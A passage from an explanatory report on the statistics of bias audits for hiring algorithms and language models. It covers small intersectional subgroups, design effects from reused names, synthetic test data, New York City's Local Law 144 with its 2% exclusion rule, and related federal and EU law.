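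Reweighting also makes the overall estimate less precise. Suppose the auditor samples 100 people from the cell that makes up 0.4% of the population and 100 from everyone else. If both groups have similar rates, the reweighted overall rate is only about as precise as one from a random sample of 101 people, because the records from the small cell get almost no weight. Reweighting cannot correct for sampled people who are unrepresentative of their cell. For example, members of parliament sit for well-lit official portraits, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on less controlled photographs.

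### Résumé experiments on language models

Auditors of language models can invent their cases, so they can make subgroups equal in size with almost no extra effort. The usual design comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers matching applications under different names. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work histories, education and skills at random from the patterns in 25,000 real résumés, and gave each applicant a name that signalled race and sex. Each of the four combinations of race and sex had about 90,000 résumés. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100.

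| Score relative to white men | White | Black | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.16 |

Averaged over both sexes, a Black name lowered the score by 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. The penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women partly cancelled out in that average, so an audit by race alone would have missed most of the pattern.

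The effects are small. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get an interview. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's 1.7 points higher. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. The version published in PNAS Nexus in 2025 covers five models. According to the researchers' own summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most scored Black men below white men. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that search a pool of résumés for the best matches, and found Black men at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases.

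In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models make yes-or-no decisions about 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, although An and colleagues had found that it gave women higher scores. The two audits used different profiles and asked for different kinds of judgement, so neither result describes the model in general. Gao and colleagues created all four combinations of race and sex but report the race gap and the sex gap separately, so a penalty confined to Black men might not show up in their averages.

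*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) used prompts that stated race and sex directly instead of implying them through names. Eighteen models rated 32 fictional people ten times each for a loan, a job interview and a flat, for a total of 17,280 ratings. In all three settings, white men without degrees had the lowest average rating of the eight groups defined by race, sex and education. Black women with degrees had the highest, by 2.9 to 3.7 points out of 100.

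Chupilkin argues that broad categories can obscure the position of white men without degrees, but the separate effects of gender, race and education predict this group's ratings almost exactly. Women, Black applicants and graduates each received higher ratings. Subtracting half of each effect from the overall average predicts 75.8, 92.9 and 86.7 for white men without degrees, and their actual averages were 75.9, 92.7 and 86.6. The combination is worth reporting because it shows who fares worst, but here it reveals almost no harm beyond the sum of the separate effects. An and colleagues' results for Black men differ, because the effect of race reversed between men and women.

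In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a salary gap between men and women that an audit by sex alone would have caught. They turned 2,484 résumés into 12 versions each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and planned 1.49 million requests to five models. On average, the models estimated higher salaries for men in every racial group, with overall gaps of 1% to 3%. But besides having different names and pronouns, men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and women's used words such as "empathetic". In a separate test on 300 résumés, names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the adjectives and similar phrases explained the rest.

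In a check of whether models recognised the groups, four models given the full profile identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98% of the time. They identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones as intended, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. An auditor can therefore fill a cell with thousands of résumés that the model does not associate with the intended group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signals of the same group are not interchangeable.

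Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models and found no significant demographic difference. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in rankings of four, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic signal. The comparisons did not isolate every combination of race and sex, so a gap confined to one combination remains possible.

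Audits even disagree about which group is treated worst. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. All these audits had large cells, so a shortage of responses is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The audits used different models, tasks and signals, and many also used different small sets of names to represent each group.

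### Why many prompts can be little evidence

Responses to the same name tend to be alike, because a model may associate a particular name with an age, a social class or a famous person as well as a race. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of all variation in the responses that lies between names. If each name appears in m responses, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

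The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. It gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. With 10,000 responses from 20 names and a ρ of 0.02, m is 500 and the design effect is 10.98, so the effective sample size is about 900.

| Responses | Names | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 11.0 | 911 |
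| 100,000 | 20 | 101.0 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0 | 5,051 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 9,259 |

With 20 names, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000, however many prompts the auditor sends. Sending ten times as many prompts increases it by less than 10%, but it grows more than fivefold if the auditor uses ten times as many names.

Even a correlation of 0.02 means that, for a yes-or-no decision with a selection rate of 50%, the rates for individual names in the same group have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Suppose each of four cells has five names and 2,500 responses. An auditor who treats the responses as independent will calculate a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points between two cells. Allowing for the design effect raises it to about 13 points.

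Having so few names also makes the standard error uncertain. Anglin found that intervals for grouped data are accurate only if the analyst adjusts both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups. With five names in each of two cells, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to about 2.31 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 15 points.

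Some published audits use very few names. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, collected 402,500 responses but used only four author names for each combination of sex and race. Each combination had about 40,000 responses, which at a ρ of 0.02 would be equivalent to about 200 independent responses. The correlation can be much higher than 0.02. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

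Repeating an identical request is the extreme case. If a model gives the same answer every time, ρ is 1, and ten repetitions provide no more information than one. Repetition can also inflate measures of effect size that divide a gap by the spread of scores within a group. A gap of 2 points is 0.2 standard deviations if scores typically vary by 10 points, but 2 standard deviations if they vary by 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit, found differences of more than 2 standard deviations and attributes the largest partly to near-identical repeated scores.

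The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between responses in the same cluster to the ordinary formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes it as a sliding scale between treating every response as independent and treating each cluster as a single observation. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for this method and notes that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

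The auditor must also cluster standard errors by the right variable. An and colleagues clustered by job position, and Gao and colleagues by job posting. When the same posting appears with names from every group, a model's strictness about that posting affects all the groups and largely cancels out of the comparison. But each name belongs to only one group, so the effect of that particular name does not cancel. An and colleagues also repeated their analysis on 500 random subsamples of résumés, but if the same names recurred throughout the data, each subsample would have contained nearly all of them.

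This matters for a gap as small as the 0.30 points between Black and white men. With 20 names per cell, for example, the gap would no longer be significant if the names' average scores varied within each cell with a standard deviation above about half a point. The pattern recurs in most of the five models, but this is only limited reassurance because models trained on similar text may score the same names similarly.

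Newer designs use more names or account for the choice of names in the analysis. Keita and colleagues assigned between 670 and 1,452 full names to each group and used each on at most 12 résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names in each of eight race-and-sex cells. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names per cell and checks whether its results hold when each name is removed in turn. This check would reveal one very unusual name, but not a set of five that happens to be slightly unrepresentative. Vohra and Ravikiran also used five names per cell, but their model includes a separate random effect for each name, so their intervals reflect the differences between names.

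A balanced design can give misleading results when an auditor analyses only part of it. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a bias of 0.32 points against Black applicants. The groups in that subsample had received different applications, and the difference fell to 0.01 once the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Adding cases where precision is short

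An auditor can also use adaptive sampling, in which a first round of cases determines where to collect more. For estimating several rates with a fixed total, the best allocation makes each cell's size proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the cell's rate, because estimates of rates near 50% vary the most. With IBM's error rates, the 1,270 faces would have included about 543 darker-skinned women and 62 lighter-skinned men. This would have reduced the margin of error for darker-skinned women from nearly 6 percentage points to 4.

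Those rates are unknown in advance, and a small first round can give misleading estimates. If it finds no errors among 50 lighter-skinned men, the formula allocates no more cases to them, as if their rate were known exactly. Setting a minimum number of cases per cell prevents this. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes a related method, active testing, which selects individual cases for labelling to estimate a model's average error efficiently and without bias. An auditor would have to apply it to each cell separately, because cases chosen to estimate the overall error may include few from a rare group.

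Adding data after seeing a result also raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests a fair system at the 5% level and, if the result is not significant, doubles the sample and tests again. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 8%. Requiring a difference of 2.18 standard errors at both tests, instead of 1.96, brings it back to 5%. If the auditor adds cases only to cells that looked bad in the first round, the combined estimates will exaggerate the disparity, so the auditor should estimate it separately using only the new cases.

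Vohra and Ravikiran's first estimate of the ranking gap between Black and white applicants in hiring was too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.067 places, the size reported in earlier research. They openly extended the audit by 12,000 ranking slots, reported these separately from the planned tests, and could then rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. They could not rule out the published difference in lending or triage. To test their method, they also planted artificial disparities in the triage data. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but its estimate for a planted disparity of 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero.

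### Synthetic people for rare cells

Some cells are so rare that even a deliberate search finds too few members, and an invented record may have no known outcome. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel et al., 2023) proposes filling such cells with synthetic test data. The auditor trains a generative model on the real test records, uses it to produce many artificial members of the cell, and measures the system's performance on them.

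Generating more synthetic records does not add evidence about real people. Herlihy and colleagues' diabetes data included six Hispanic women over 80. Generating 10,000 synthetic records for this group would shrink the standard margin of error around a 50% rate from 40 percentage points to 1, but that margin would apply only to the rate in the generator's output. All 10,000 records share the generator's mistakes, much as responses to one name share that name's peculiarities.

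Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. They report that the resulting intervals reliably contain the true performance. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) covers the case where analysts have no real data. It finds that training and testing a model on one generator's output gives a biased and unstable estimate of the model's error. Testing the model on output from other generators reduces both the bias and the instability.

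The useful information in synthetic records comes from real people outside the cell. A generator can learn how illness varies with age from all the patients and apply this to Hispanic women over 80. This method therefore borrows information from other groups, as shrinkage does, and has the same weakness. If the system fails these women for a reason the six records do not reveal, every generator will probably miss it, and their agreement will make the interval look more trustworthy than it is.

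An auditor has to assume more to estimate an error rate than to estimate a selection rate. For a selection rate, the auditor can run the real system on artificial applicants, so the generator only has to produce realistic applicants. For an error rate, the generator must also produce the correct outcome for each record, such as whether a patient returned to hospital, and the relationship between record and outcome may be what differs in the cell. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* analyzes theoretically how synthetic records can improve estimates from a small, fixed test set, but a better estimate of overall error does not guarantee a better one for a cell of six. Van Breugel and colleagues note that their method may still show how performance changes between scenarios when its absolute estimates are inaccurate. An auditor could use it to decide which rare cells to find real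 cases for, and base any finding of bias on those cases.

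## Which groups the rules require and when small ones may be left out

Auditors who run experiments can create as many applicants as they need, but an employer's auditor has to work with whoever applied. Where the law requires an audit, it also specifies which groups the auditor must report and which small ones they may leave out.

### New York City's law and its rule

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York City's law the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).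 An audit must include:

- the impact ratio of each sex
- the impact ratio of each racial or ethnic category
- the impact ratio of each combination of sex with race or ethnicity
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown

If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

The categories come from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger US employers file with the EEOC each year. The rule's examples use two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, which make 14 cells. The rule does not require auditors to examine age, so an auditor can comply without examining Black women over 50 separately. It also sets no minimum ratio, so a poor result does not by itself stop an employer from using the tool.

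An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. If the auditor follows this rule, a reader can work out the missing ratio from those figures.

The department illustrates the calculations with a résumé-screening tool that assessed 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The table shows five of the 14 cells.

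| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 | 16.0% |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 8.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.88 | 0.9% |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.7% |

Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial category is 0.84. Of the 23 ratios in the example, only the one for Native American women is below 0.8. The auditor may omit that cell and the other two below 2%, which would make 0.81 the lowest remaining ratio.

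The omission does little harm in this case. Native American women fail the four-fifths rule, but their ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them, and their observed gap from white men is only 0.9 standard errors. Black men pass the rule even though their gap is 2.5 standard errors, which is significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for 13 comparisons.

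The example also contains a mistake that an auditor should be able to catch. The table by race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the combined table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The overall rate cannot be higher than both, so these figures cannot all be right. Together, the two cells show 172 selected out of 395, which makes the ratio 0.84 instead of the stated 0.97.

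### What commenters asked for and what the city changed

The department published two drafts before the final rule. The second draft set no cut-off for categories with few or no members, as the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out in its testimony (NYCLU, 2023). Others raised the same problem in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology warned that ratios for small combined groups would be unstable, so an employer might see no difference in a small sample and find a substantial one later, or the reverse. The software company retrain.ai asked the city to define an adequate sample and explain what an auditor should do without one.

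Some business groups opposed combined categories altogether. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the city to require only separate tests for sex and race, because the EEOC does not require more. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that employers do not usually collect combined data, since applicants report their sex and race in separate questions. This objection is weak where the employer keeps both answers in the same record, because the auditor can cross-tabulate them.

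The city kept the combined categories and added the 2% exclusion. It also required auditors to report the number of people in unknown categories, and clarified that summaries must include the number of applicants in each category. BABL AI, an auditing firm, had asked for these counts in audits of scoring tools because they help readers judge how uncertain a ratio is. The counts may be the most useful of the changes, since readers can use them to calculate confidence intervals, which the rule does not require.

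The city's final rule includes no guidance on interpreting many ratios together, although Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, had asked for it. Credo AI noted that if an employer uses a tool for many kinds of job, some of those jobs will show a disparity by chance even when the tool is fair.

Credo AI also wanted scoring tools tested at cut-offs above the median, up to the 95th percentile, because employers often advance only the top scorers. Those tests would be more realistic but less precise. In a group of 100 people who score like everyone else, about 50 will score above the median, and the standard error of that rate will be a tenth of the rate itself. Only about five will score above the 95th percentile, and the standard error will then be nearly half of the rate.

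The city also did not define how much data is enough. If an employer has too few records of the tool's actual use for a "statistically significant bias audit", it may use test data, meaning any other data. Statistical significance is a property of a result, so it is unclear what the phrase means for a whole audit. In the rule's examples, six months of records are too few and three years are enough, but the examples do not give the number of applicants, which matters far more than the number of months.

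### Why 2% is a poor measure of too little data

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in the subgroup and hardly at all on their share of the data. A percentage threshold can therefore exempt subgroups in a large audit that have enough people for a precise estimate, and include subgroups in a small audit that have too few.

| People in the audit | Smallest cell the auditor must include | 95% margin around a 50% rate |
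|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

An auditor may leave out a cell of 9,999 in an audit of 500,000 people, even though its rate is known to within a percentage point, but must include a cell of ten in an audit of 500. In a comment on the city's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications in one year. An audit of all of them could omit a category with more than 7,000 applications.

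Small cells left in an audit can distort the results for every other cell, because the category with the highest selection rate is the reference for every ratio. Suppose a tool gives each of 500 applicants a 20% chance of selection, and the observed rate is exactly 20% in every cell except one with ten people. If the tool selects three or more of those ten, their rate is at least 30%, and every other cell's ratio is 0.67 or lower. This will happen in about 32% of audits. With three cells of ten, at least one will have this effect in about 69% of audits. An employer could then appear to disadvantage almost all its applicants because the tool selected one more person than expected from a small cell.

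The rule's second example comes close to this. It covers 168 people, so the 2% threshold is 3.4 people and the auditor must include even a cell of four. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, so their cell and the cell of 16 Hispanic men are jointly the reference. Ten of the 14 combined ratios are below 0.8. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his cell would have been the only reference, and nearly every other ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

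Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object to the exclusion for a different reason, which is that they think it lets auditors leave out the groups most likely to suffer from bias. In their census figures for New York City, one group, people of two or more races, makes up more than 2% of the population but falls below that share when divided by sex, with women at 1.8% and men at 1.6%.

They recommend abolishing the 2% rule, but that alone would let even more of the tiny cells become the reference. The city could avoid both problems by requiring a confidence interval for every cell and comparing each cell with everyone outside it, as the size-adaptive test does. If regulators still want a cut-off, a minimum number of people selected and rejected would fit the statistics much better than a percentage.

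### The Uniform Guidelines on small numbers

The EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures also use a 2% figure, but with a different base. Under section 15, employers should check each year for adverse impact on every racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. If a group makes up 5% of local workers but only 1% of applicants, perhaps because the employer has a bad reputation among its members, the guidelines still call for a check, whereas an auditor in New York may leave the group out.

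The guidelines also discount gaps that rest on small numbers. In official questions and answers from 1979, the EEOC and other federal agencies gave the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies considered it generally inappropriate to take enforcement action when one different hiring decision would reverse which group had the higher rate.

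This test is easy to apply and uses actual counts, so it fits the problem better than New York's percentage, but it can't replace a significance test. In the city's first example, two decisions would have to change for Native American women to overtake white men, even though the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

In the same questions and answers, the agencies wrote that the guidelines do not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, but that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. General Motors' record of hiring Black women before 1970 would have given the EEOC reason to look further.

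### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published under the New York law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combined group rather than by sex alone.

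According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, an earlier search by Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports with 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, although the earlier one seems more favourable. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being 0.8 or lower, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one that low. The share of audits with a low ratio is therefore a poor measure of how unfair the tools are, especially as the largest gap between cells is biased upward.

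Auditors often used the 2% exclusion, most frequently for Native Americans and for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. In Wright and colleagues' collection, 20% of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

The auditors also chose the reference group differently. Under the rule, no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54% of audits. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, which combined results in a way that sometimes made a less selected group the reference. In another case, the auditor apparently chose the reference only from groups above 2% of the data but still reported ratios for smaller groups. That departs from the rule's formula, but it stops some very small groups from determining every other group's ratio.

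Missing data caused a larger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

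The city's first example has 250 unknown applicants. The formula gives a range of 32% to 70% for white men and 3% to 96% for Native American women. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Even so, a few missing answers can outweigh all the data an audit has on a small cell.

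The rule allows audits to pool records from several employers, which can make small cells larger. An employer that has used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. One employer may set a much higher cut-off than another, so a pooled ratio can hide a disparity at either. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked the city to make auditors distinguish the employer's own data from the rest, so that readers could see the limits of pooling without losing its benefit, but the final rule does not require this.

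Some audits used test data that contained no information about real applicants. In one, a random number generator produced the scores, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. Because a random generator can produce scores for any subgroup, such an audit can look complete even for the groups the auditor knows least about.

### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others may not have broken the law, because the rule covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

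New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

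DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Because the department has difficulty establishing whether an audit exists, it is unlikely to have scrutinised auditors' reasons for omitting a cell.

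### Federal, state and European law in late 2026

Few other laws prescribe a comparison of combined groups.

| Law | Does it require bias testing? | Does it require combined groups? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Yes, sex with race or ethnicity |
| Uniform Guidelines | Yes, yearly checks for adverse impact | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No, but it bans discriminatory uses of AI | No |
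| California civil rights law | No, but it bans discrimination on combined grounds | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, examination of data used in high-risk systems | No |

The federal government is abandoning the approach behind the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. These provisions let workers challenge a practice for its unequal results without proving intent. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Federal Trade Commission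 has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The legal opinion did not change the statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and claims under state law remain available (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Burrows, a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated decisions. An employer that stops checking for adverse impact therefore still risks being sued, and will have less evidence to defend itself with.

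Another federal change could directly affect New York's audits. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an article opposing the plan, explains that the EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report and invited public comment until 24 August. The city's rule defines its categories as those that employers must report on that form. If the requirement ends, the city will probably need to write its own list, and it could reconsider the 2% threshold at the same time.

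Illinois has required employers to give notice of certain uses of AI since 1 January 2026, and prohibits uses that discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law does not prescribe an audit or a list of groups. California's legislature made explicit in 2024 that its civil rights laws cover discrimination based on a combination of protected characteristics. Plaintiffs there can therefore bring the kind of claim that the women in the General Motors case lost, but they must still find the evidence.

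The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Article 10 requires its developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. It sets no impact ratio, minimum group size or list of intersectional subgroups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

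EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, a difficulty that American auditors rarely face. Article 10(5) of the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

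These conditions protect privacy, but they make small cells harder to study because they limit the usual remedies, which are combining several years of records or sharing them between organisations. A developer could reduce this conflict by keeping only the number of people and the number selected in each cell. Even these totals can reveal individual decisions when a cell has one or two members, so the smallest groups would need further protection.

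## Audits of deployed systems from real records

Outsiders seldom see the records of a commercial hiring tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, a model scored every applicant and recommended those who reached a cut-off, on average 58% of applicants. The researchers treat the other applicants as rejected, because a typical position attracted too many applications for an employer to review them all.

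### Adverse impact position by position

With all positions pooled, every racial group's impact ratio was at least 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar result. But the federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact in many positions.

| | Pooled selection rate | Ratio of pooled rates | Average ratio across positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
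|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out when the jobs are pooled. New York City's official example for Local Law 144 appears to pool positions and employers this way, so an audit that follows it could miss every position in the last column.

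A position counts as having an adverse impact on a group only if it meets two conditions. The group's impact ratio must be below 0.8, and its gap from the most selected group must be at least 1.96 standard errors:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. Suppose a model recommends 180 of 300 white applicants and 14 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.78, but z is only 1.4, so the position does not count. It would count only if the model recommended 12 or fewer of the 30 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67 or lower.

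In the last column, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction removes 40% of the findings for Black applicants and 87% of those for Hispanic applicants. If the models treated everyone alike, roughly 2.5% of positions, or about 19, would show a significant disadvantage for a given group by chance. The 136 uncorrected findings for Black applicants far exceed that number, while the 46 for Hispanic applicants exceed it by much less. Chance could also produce more than 19 findings, because each group is compared with whichever group did best, which makes false alarms more common.

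The average impact ratios in the table are lower than the ratios of the pooled rates because each position has its own reference group. Suppose one position has selection rates of 60% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants, and another, with the same numbers of applicants, has the reverse. Both groups have a pooled rate of 55% and a pooled ratio of 1, but each has an average ratio of 0.92. White applicants can therefore have the highest pooled rate but an average ratio of only 0.96. Chance also lowers these averages because it helps determine which group has the highest rate, so the average of 0.84 for Black applicants somewhat overstates the disparity.

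If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced. This figure could also be too high, because chance inflates the gaps in positions that pass the test, or too low, because the count omits every real disparity that fails it.

### Race and sex within a position

Dividing the data by position has the same effect on precision as adding an attribute with 1,746 categories. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race, which left about half of the positions for each group. The minimum seems to apply to the whole position, not to each group, so some comparisons could still involve very few people. Suppose a model recommends 180 of 300 white applicants and none of three Black applicants. The z-score of 2.1 is significant at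 the 5% level, but a model that selects 60% of applicants regardless of race would reject all three about 6% of the time. A minimum for each group, or an exact test, would prevent such findings.

The paper's main text covers only race, but an appendix reports race and sex together. The table shows the corrected results. The numbers of positions tested for the combined groups can be calculated from the published percentages.

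| | Positions tested | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black applicants | 772 | 0.84 | 82 (10.6%) | 26% |
| Black women | about 660 | 0.80 | 56 (8.5%) | 44% |
| Black men | about 734 | 0.81 | 71 (9.7%) | 35% |
| All Asian applicants | 883 | 0.87 | 47 (5.3%) | 15% |
| Asian women | about 851 | 0.81 | 57 (6.7%) | 20% |
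| Asian men | about 860 | 0.83 | 45 (5.2%) | 19% |

For Black applicants, adding sex to the analysis makes the average ratio look worse but reduces the share of positions with a significant disparity. Both changes would occur even if sex made no difference to how the models treated Black applicants. The most selected of many race-and-sex groups will usually have a higher observed rate than the most selected racial group, which lowers every ratio. Splitting applicants by sex also leaves less data for each test, so fewer disparities reach significance.

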